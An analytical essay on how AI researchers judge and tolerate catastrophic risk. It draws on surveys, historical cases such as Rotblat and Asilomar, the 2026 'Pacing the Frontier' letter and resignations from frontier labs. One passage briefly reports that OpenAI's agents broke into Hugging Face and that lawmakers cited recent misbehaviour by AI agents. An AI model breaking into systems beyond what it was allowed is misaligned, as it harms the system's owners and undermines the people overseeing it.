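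Even so, oddly few people put extinction first. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, more than almost any other harm on UCL's list could plausibly cause. Researchers may expect the danger to arrive long after they retire. They may have been thinking of permanent disempowerment, which Grace's question included, and AI Impacts concedes that respondents may have put little of their probability on literal extinction. Or they may accept the number in the abstract without feeling it, as the If Anyone Builds It essay suggests many engineers do. Only this last explanation would suggest that researchers are discounting a warning they believe.

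O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and not as a potential superintelligence. The survey answers about worries are consistent with this conclusion, but half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable, which doesn't fit it well.

### Inevitability and speed

In the UCL team's survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew reports that 29% of the whole sample favoured maximum speed and about four in ten opposed it.

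The replaceability argument would explain the link. If AGI is coming whatever anyone does, going slowly only delays the benefits. But enthusiasm could explain it just as well. Someone who loves the idea of AGI may want it soon and also readily believe it will come. Respondents answered the survey only once, so it can't show which view came first.

A follow-up survey question could help separate the explanations by asking researchers who call AGI inevitable how fast they would want development to go if every company and government had agreed to a limit. If they want speed only because they think nobody can stop AGI, many should choose a slower pace, but if they are simply keen on AGI, the agreement shouldn't change their answer much.

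People who believed AGI was inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (about 5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed). Those who disagreed were more likely to name hype (10%, compared with 2%). So as a group, the believers were both more supportive of speed and more afraid of catastrophe. This resembles the puzzle of Carlsmith and Hubinger on a larger scale, but different believers may have held the two views, since the 95% who named some other worry could account for all the extra support for speed.

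"Inevitable" also doesn't specify a date, and the UCL team did not define AGI. A researcher who expects AGI in 2200 and one who expects it in 2027 could both agree with the statement, although only the second has much reason to think about AGI when choosing a job.

Researchers may have become more cautious since 2024. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This figure isn't directly comparable with the UCL result, because a person can oppose maximum speed without wanting a slowdown. Without the new survey's sample, wording and response rate, it is unclear whether researchers changed their minds or different people answered a different question.

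"Slowing or stopping" also combines two positions that imply very different tolerances for risk. The public seems to distinguish between them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that a September 2026 poll found Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Field's survey had a more useful question about when people should build AGI, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces. The four possible answers were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Field also defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

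Petitions can't replace such questions. At frontier AI companies, 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their signatures show that concern is widespread at these companies, but not what share of their colleagues declined to sign or never saw the petition.

### High risks and high benefits together

The affect heuristic predicts that people who expect large benefits from a technology will tend to see little danger in it. Luye Bao and two colleagues tested a similar idea in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, published in 2025, which had a response rate of about 8%. They used latent profile analysis, which groups people by their patterns of answers, and compared the scientists with members of the public. O'Donovan and his co-authors summarise the results.

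| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, so the affect heuristic can't fully explain why people work on AI, though it may have some influence. If the "positive" group consists of people who saw high benefits and low risks, then about two-thirds of the scientists who saw high benefits also saw high risks, compared with 83% of members of the public who saw high benefits. These scientists were therefore more likely than such members of the public to see low risks, perhaps because they know more about the technology or like it more.

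Experts are more hopeful than the public in other surveys too. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States and more than 5,000 other Americans. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with only 17% of the public. Both groups wanted more regulation.

A smaller survey found much gloomier views among people who work on AI. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared 76 academics and industry professionals in the field with 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans, who answered in 2025. Among the practitioners, 46% thought AI's effect on society was already negative, and 51% expected it to be negative in the future, compared with 83% and 77% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners who think the field is doing harm may stay in it to steer it towards something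 better. This is the guardian's reason for staying, though Loakman and Lin didn't ask practitioners whether it was theirs. They may also need the income or think their own project is an exception.

These figures could easily be wrong for the field as a whole. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. Even in a random sample of 76, a result of 51% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. People who think AI is bad for society may also have been more willing to respond.

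Two-thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, and a large majority worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others. But according to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL team's fuller report, respondents wanted the public to take part "downstream, not upstream". They would consult people about how to use AI after researchers have decided what to build. When a risk is imposed on people, they should be consulted earlier, because they can refuse a danger only before someone creates it.

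### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, noticed that people's confidence in a missile's accuracy depended on how close they were to the work. The engineers who built and tested the systems knew about the awkward results and had many doubts. Critics who distrusted the whole programme also had doubts. The most confident people were one step removed from the work, such as officials who relied on the missiles but had not produced the test data. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of doubt against distance from the work dips in the middle.

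NASA's risk estimates for the Space Shuttle fit this pattern, since the working engineers saw far more danger than their managers did. If AI followed it too, the people who train models would have the most doubts about them, and the executives, investors and officials who rely on those people would have the fewest.

O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support a similar idea, that "distance lends enchantment", because there is more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology. Their survey is poorly suited to testing this. It found a wide variety of opinions, but researchers can disagree with one another even if each of them is certain. The team also compared researchers with the general public, who are mostly at the far end of MacKenzie's graph, and had no separate sample of the committed users in the middle.

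The differences between industry and academia are mixed evidence for the trough. UCL respondents who worked for companies were more likely than university researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Their confidence fits the trough if most of them apply other companies' models to their own products, which would put them in the middle group, but not if they train models themselves. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% to 4%), as makers who know a technology's faults might. Similar shares of both groups thought that most people don't understand AI's risks and that computer scientists are the best people to judge them.

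The company researchers Field and colleagues interviewed fit the trough less well, because they are about as close to the technology as anyone can be, yet were more inclined than academics to believe in explosive growth. In Grace's survey, the median probability given to extinction or something like it was at least 5% among both industry and academic respondents. Those who had thought most about advanced AI gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those who had thought less about it.

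Field's earlier survey found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. Some experts may have been complacent because they knew little about AI safety. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about it, so their concern may have come before their familiarity.

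National security experts are a better match for the middle group, because many rely on AI but few build it. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40% of those surveyed put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050 at 5% or more. This suggests less confidence than MacKenzie found among people who relied on missiles. However, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey, and experts who shared its concerns may have been more willing to take part.

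MacKenzie's pattern is difficult to apply to AI partly because there are two things to doubt. An engineer who doubted a missile's accuracy doubted only that it would work. An AI researcher may be sure that models will become enormously capable but very unsure that anyone can control them, while an academic may doubt that they will become so capable and therefore hardly consider whether they can be controlled. The trough could fall in a different group for each question. A proper test would put both questions to people who train frontier models, people who sell them, engineers at the companies that buy them, and outsiders. It would also ask for a lowest and a highest plausible figure, because the gap between them measures a person's doubt better than a single number does.

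### How much risk researchers would accept

None of these surveys asked AI researchers for the largest chance of catastrophe they would accept. Grace asked for risk estimates, and UCL asked about worries and whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall. Someone who says they do might quit at a 1% chance of extinction or continue at 20%. The surveys also didn't test whether describing the work as a historic mission changes researchers' answers.

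A survey of 475 AAAI members, published in 2025, came closest to measuring researchers' tolerance for risk. It asked them to choose between designing AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and pursuing AGI directly, and 77% chose the first. This shows that most put safety ahead of speed in principle. But few people would say they prefer an unacceptable risk, and the answers don't show how much risk the respondents consider acceptable.

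The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports on a national security survey that measured 111 experts' tolerance for risk. Each expert compared the probability of an AI catastrophe with the highest probability at which they would still want the United States to push for leadership in AI. 61% judged that the probability had already reached or exceeded that limit.

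Only 40% of them thought a catastrophe had a 5% chance or more, yet 61% thought the danger had reached their limit. If both questions referred to the same catastrophe and the same people answered them, at least 21% must have set a limit below 5%. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI researchers, because no survey has asked them for their limit.

An experiment could measure both researchers' tolerance for risk and the effect of mission framing. Each researcher would read about an imaginary AI project with the same pay, benefits and safeguards. Half would read that a small team is making history on behalf of humanity, and half that a company is working on the next version of its product. All would then be told that independent reviewers put the chance of an accident that kills 10,000 members of the public at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, with the figure chosen at random. They would say whether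 the project should go ahead and whether they would join it. The share who say yes at each level would show how tolerance falls as danger rises, without requiring researchers to come up with a number for their own limit.

A second group would see the project's test results instead of the reviewers' figure and estimate the chance of the accident themselves. If the mission story lowers these estimates, it makes the danger look smaller. If it raises approval in the first group, where everyone is given the same figure, it makes people more willing to accept a known danger. The experimenters should also ask the first group whether they believed the reviewers' figure, in case readers of the mission story assumed a lower one.

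Suppose that at a 1% risk, 40% of researchers would approve the ordinary project and 50% would approve the historic one. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 390 people for each version, or about 5,200 invitations at Grace's response rate and 18,000 at UCL's. The experimenters could also vary whether the danger falls on the public or on staff who volunteer, to see whether the story affects approval of imposed and chosen risks differently. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points between the story's effects in those two cases would take about 3,100 people in all.

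The experiment would work best if no participant could guess its purpose. The invitation should be vague, as Grace's was, and each person should see only one version of the project. AI researchers have heard so many grand claims about their field that some would recognise the mission story at once, and a few might rate the project lower because of it.

A positive result would show that the story can change a judgement in a survey, where a bold answer has no consequences. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because one paragraph is a weak substitute for years at a company where everyone talks about the mission. A panel could study those years directly by asking people about the highest acceptable risk before they join a frontier AI company and again a year later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, already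 questions AI scientists and other experts every month, and a panel like this could add the question.

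## Refusals, resignations and calls for restraint

No survey has measured how much risk would make AI researchers stop, but some scientists have shown their own limits by refusing historic work or leaving it.

### Rotblat and Meitner

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos before the bomb was finished. He had realised in February 1939, while still in Poland, that splitting uranium atoms might cause an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said he tried to push the idea out of his mind because he believed scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. But Germans had done much of the research on fission, and he feared they would have fewer scruples. After Germany overran Poland that September, he began work in England on a bomb so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using one.

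Deterrence was a reason to continue only while Germany might build a bomb. When Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944, he saw how much effort the Americans needed, even with their industry intact, and doubted that Germany could match it. He still worked there for most of the year, in case the Germans had found a shortcut.

*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay on leaving the Manhattan Project, describes his "disagreeable shock" in March 1944 when General Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then allies and were losing thousands of people a day. Niels Bohr also told Rotblat that he foresaw a nuclear arms race. Rotblat asked to leave when he learned near the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project.

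The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he used the dates in the file to show that its main claims were false. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat's official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The United States barred him until 1964, according to The Independent.

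Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Those with qualms most often stayed because they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. In the bookkeeping rule, r + b > d × L, curiosity and careers count toward r, and the lives saved count toward b. Rotblat did not list a wish to make history among the reasons, but he was explaining other people's choices forty years later.

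*Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat in *Science*, calls him the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb. Nobody can be sure he was the only one, because others may have given personal reasons for leaving and never corrected them. Rotblat's own official reason was that he wanted to look for his wife, and historians would have recorded that if he had not corrected it.

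In 1943 the British invited Lise Meitner to join their scientists at Los Alamos, who included her nephew Otto Frisch. She had fled Berlin in 1938 and was working in Stockholm with poor equipment and few friends. She refused, saying that she would have nothing to do with a bomb, according to Ruth Lewin Sime's biography, *Lise Meitner* (1996).

Rotblat's decision depended on facts about Germany, but Meitner refused on principle, so no intelligence report could have changed her mind. People who refuse on principle can also resist the kind of argument that persuaded Robert Wilson's group to finish the bomb. The weakness of this position is that it ignores what happens if everyone on one side refuses. If Germany had been close to a bomb in 1943, the Allies would have needed physicists who were willing to build one.

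### Asilomar

Molecular biologists stopped some experiments as a group in the 1970s. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria.

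The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and researchers would still not attempt the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued similar rules in 1976.

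The leading scientists lost little by showing restraint. Because the request applied to everyone, laboratories that waited did not lose discoveries to others that carried on, which removed the pressure that Merton described. Berg, who is also famous for the pause, shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work that included recombinant DNA. AI researchers chose the same conference centre for their 2017 meeting to draw up principles for their field.

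Critics thought the biologists had gained too much from the arrangement. The organisers of the Asilomar conference limited the agenda to laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. Most of those who voted at the conference also hoped to do the experiments they were judging. Defenders reply that nobody else understood the hazards well enough to set precautions, and that the organisers invited journalists.

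The next year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents to study them. None of the board's members worked in the field, but they would have shared the danger. They reached an answer close to the scientists' own, letting the research proceed with somewhat stricter safeguards than the national rules required.

### The July statement

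On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This was a smaller request than a pause. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

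The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories wanted the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

On the first day 1,134 people signed, 867 by name and 267 anonymously. They included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it a few days later.

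Signing the statement was hardly a rebellion, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most of the named signatories at Anthropic were therefore publicly agreeing with their chief executive. The anonymous ones may have disliked publicity or had managers who were less keen on the idea.

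The statement is consistent with the race argument, but supporting tools that don't exist yet doesn't commit anyone to using them. The signatories could have shown more about their tolerance for risk by naming a condition, such as a measured speed-up in AI research, under which they would want a slowdown.

State lawmakers joined the call on 3 September, describing recent misbehaviour by AI agents as "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). A few days later, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had paused parts of its development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but Nolan reports that on 28 August it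 began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

### Two resignations

Others had publicly left AI companies over safety before Jacob Coxon. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his exit with Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in 2023 and Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024. Leike moved to Anthropic and was still there when he signed the July statement, so leaving one company over safety need not mean leaving the industry. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026.

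Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, six weeks after the July statement, which he had signed. He was 27 and had worked on making models more capable, first at OpenAI and, from May, at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He said he was leaving the industry. The Next Web notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake.

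He gave New York magazine a fuller account, which *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises in Chinese. At first the job felt much like other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. Later he became frightened of what the next models might be able to do. He made up his mind after talking with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year's plans. He said some of the people involved no longer expected government regulation in time, let alone international cooperation.

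Two colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. Their jobs may explain part of the difference. Coxon's work made models more capable, so he had reason to think it added to the danger, while Hubinger and Marks work on safety and may think their work reduces it. Hubinger weakened his own case, though, by adding that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one.

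Fortune (2026) reported that critics complained Coxon had revealed no secrets and offered no remedy. According to CTech, he did write that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public, but outsiders cannot check this claim.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI soon afterwards, did propose a remedy. He had worked there for three and a half years, led work on its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve model releases. In an essay for The Atlantic in early October, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

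Robinson said he and his colleagues were so busy with releases that they had little time to consider fundamental changes. The physicists at Los Alamos had the same problem in 1945. But Robinson's job was to make releases safer, so Coxon's explanation does not fit him. He may have concluded that reports written so quickly did too little to reduce the danger.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That week OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The cancellation is better evidence of restraint than the spokesperson's assurances, because OpenAI gave up a product.

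### Eight former employees

New York magazine published its interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 5 October. 不懂经 names five of them.

| Person | Work at the companies | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Made models more capable at OpenAI, then Anthropic | AI research that escapes human direction |
| Jeff Wu | Six years at OpenAI, then Anthropic | The reasons both companies give for racing |
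| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research at OpenAI, 2022 to 2024 | Companies that gather power now and promise to do good later |
| Pamela Mishkin | Led economic research at OpenAI | A painful change in people's working lives |
| Miles Brundage | Led policy research at OpenAI until 2024 | Companies that mark their own homework |

These eight people include Coxon and may include Robinson, so counting both gives a total of eight or nine. Not all of them resigned in 2026, and not all resigned because they feared extinction. Some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside.

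They are not a sample of AI researchers either, and the magazine had no comparable group of people who considered leaving and stayed.

Former employees' accounts of what they saw inside can still be useful. Wu told the magazine that OpenAI stressed AI's enormous benefits and played down the most extreme risks. Anthropic, he said, stressed the danger and portrayed its competitors as irresponsible. In the bookkeeping rule, OpenAI's story raises b and lowers d, while Anthropic's makes d negative for anyone who joins. Both stories lead to more powerful AI. This is one man's recollection, but he is one of the few people who have worked at both companies.

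Coxon said that Anthropic's employees call themselves ants and will move to duller, lower-status jobs when the mission requires it. This framing emphasizes the mission with hardly any heroism, and it may be more effective because people who don't expect glory won't leave when they don't get it. He also thought that staying helped people cope with feeling powerless, since they could watch the next model being developed. Another researcher warned Kokotajlo that outside the company he was nobody and had no one to protect him.

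### Should worried people leave?

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, urged safety-minded employees to quit in an open letter on 8 October. In *Bengio* (2026), he admits that he had long minimised colleagues' warnings. He says he believed what he needed to in order to keep doing work he loved, telling himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix. Because of ChatGPT, he could no longer believe this. His account is unusually direct testimony that attachment to the work lowered a scientist's risk estimate, although he is judging himself in hindsight.

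Bengio argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. A safety researcher who accepts this can no longer assume that her d is negative. Bengio also denies that any country or company is ready to build such AI safely. He concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he is recruiting for LawZero, his non-profit laboratory, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

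The main objection to resignation is that the most cautious people would leave first. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the complaints that might have improved it. Suppose managers change a policy only when at least 30% of their researchers object. If 40 of a company's 100 researchers object, the managers change the policy. If 15 of those 40 resign first, the other 25 make up only 29% of the remaining researchers, and the policy stays in place.

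Researchers who stayed have won some arguments. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also said they had helped move the company towards supporting regulation, and it backed a California bill on independent audits at the last moment. But executives were also responding to public anger, so it is hard to say how much the researchers achieved. OpenAI also fired three employees that week for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

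Insiders have influence partly because they could leave. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first if they want to keep the best researchers. That pressure works only while managers believe some researchers would leave.

The influence of a resignation depends largely on whether the person leaving can speak about it. Rotblat's departure could not influence his colleagues because he was not allowed to explain it. In 2024 OpenAI tied Kokotajlo's vested equity to a promise not to disparage the company. He refused to sign and eventually kept the equity. Coxon spoke freely and reached more people than any petition from inside had. On the other hand, the Chicago scientists who stayed in their jobs and petitioned against using the bomb had no effect.

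The best choice probably depends on the job. When an engineer who trains larger models leaves, the company loses little safety work, but someone who runs its monitoring may be replaced by a less careful successor. Researchers could use a company's records to check how often that happens, by looking at how long it took to fill safety posts after resignations and whether the team blocked or delayed as many releases as before.

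### The dissenter as hero

People who leave often keep the belief that they are at a turning point in history. Coxon wrote that no other human activity poses as much danger as AI. Bengio says that LawZero and its allies are "running our own race", which still describes the work as a race, but with a different goal. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, criticises people at AI companies for seeing themselves as prophets. People can see themselves this way just as easily when they predict doom as when they predict abundance.

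The lone dissenter is also a heroic role, and it too can distort judgement. A frightening resignation attracts more attention than a carefully qualified one. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks Coxon was sincere and had no idea how widely his post would spread, although Coxon had arranged an exclusive newspaper story in advance. Lambert considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and says that employees of the leading companies work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. If Lambert is right, their forecasts may remain distorted after they resign. Coxon's lost equity is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that his forecast was accurate.

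The rule helps show why the same story can support both decisions. With r at 1, b at 2 and L at 1,000, the tolerated risk is 0.3%. If a sense of historic importance makes both the benefit and the loss ten times as large, the tolerated risk falls to 21 / 10,000, or 0.21%, because the researcher's private reward stays the same while the loss grows. A mission story therefore makes people more tolerant of danger only when it increases the promised benefit much more than the possible loss, or when it persuades them that their own work adds little danger.

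Robinson's proposal depends less on anyone's character. A well-run nuclear plant is safe even when nobody there is especially brave. Rotblat, who shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear weapons, did not rely on courage either. He wrote in 1985 that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation, and that the most important thing was to prevent one.
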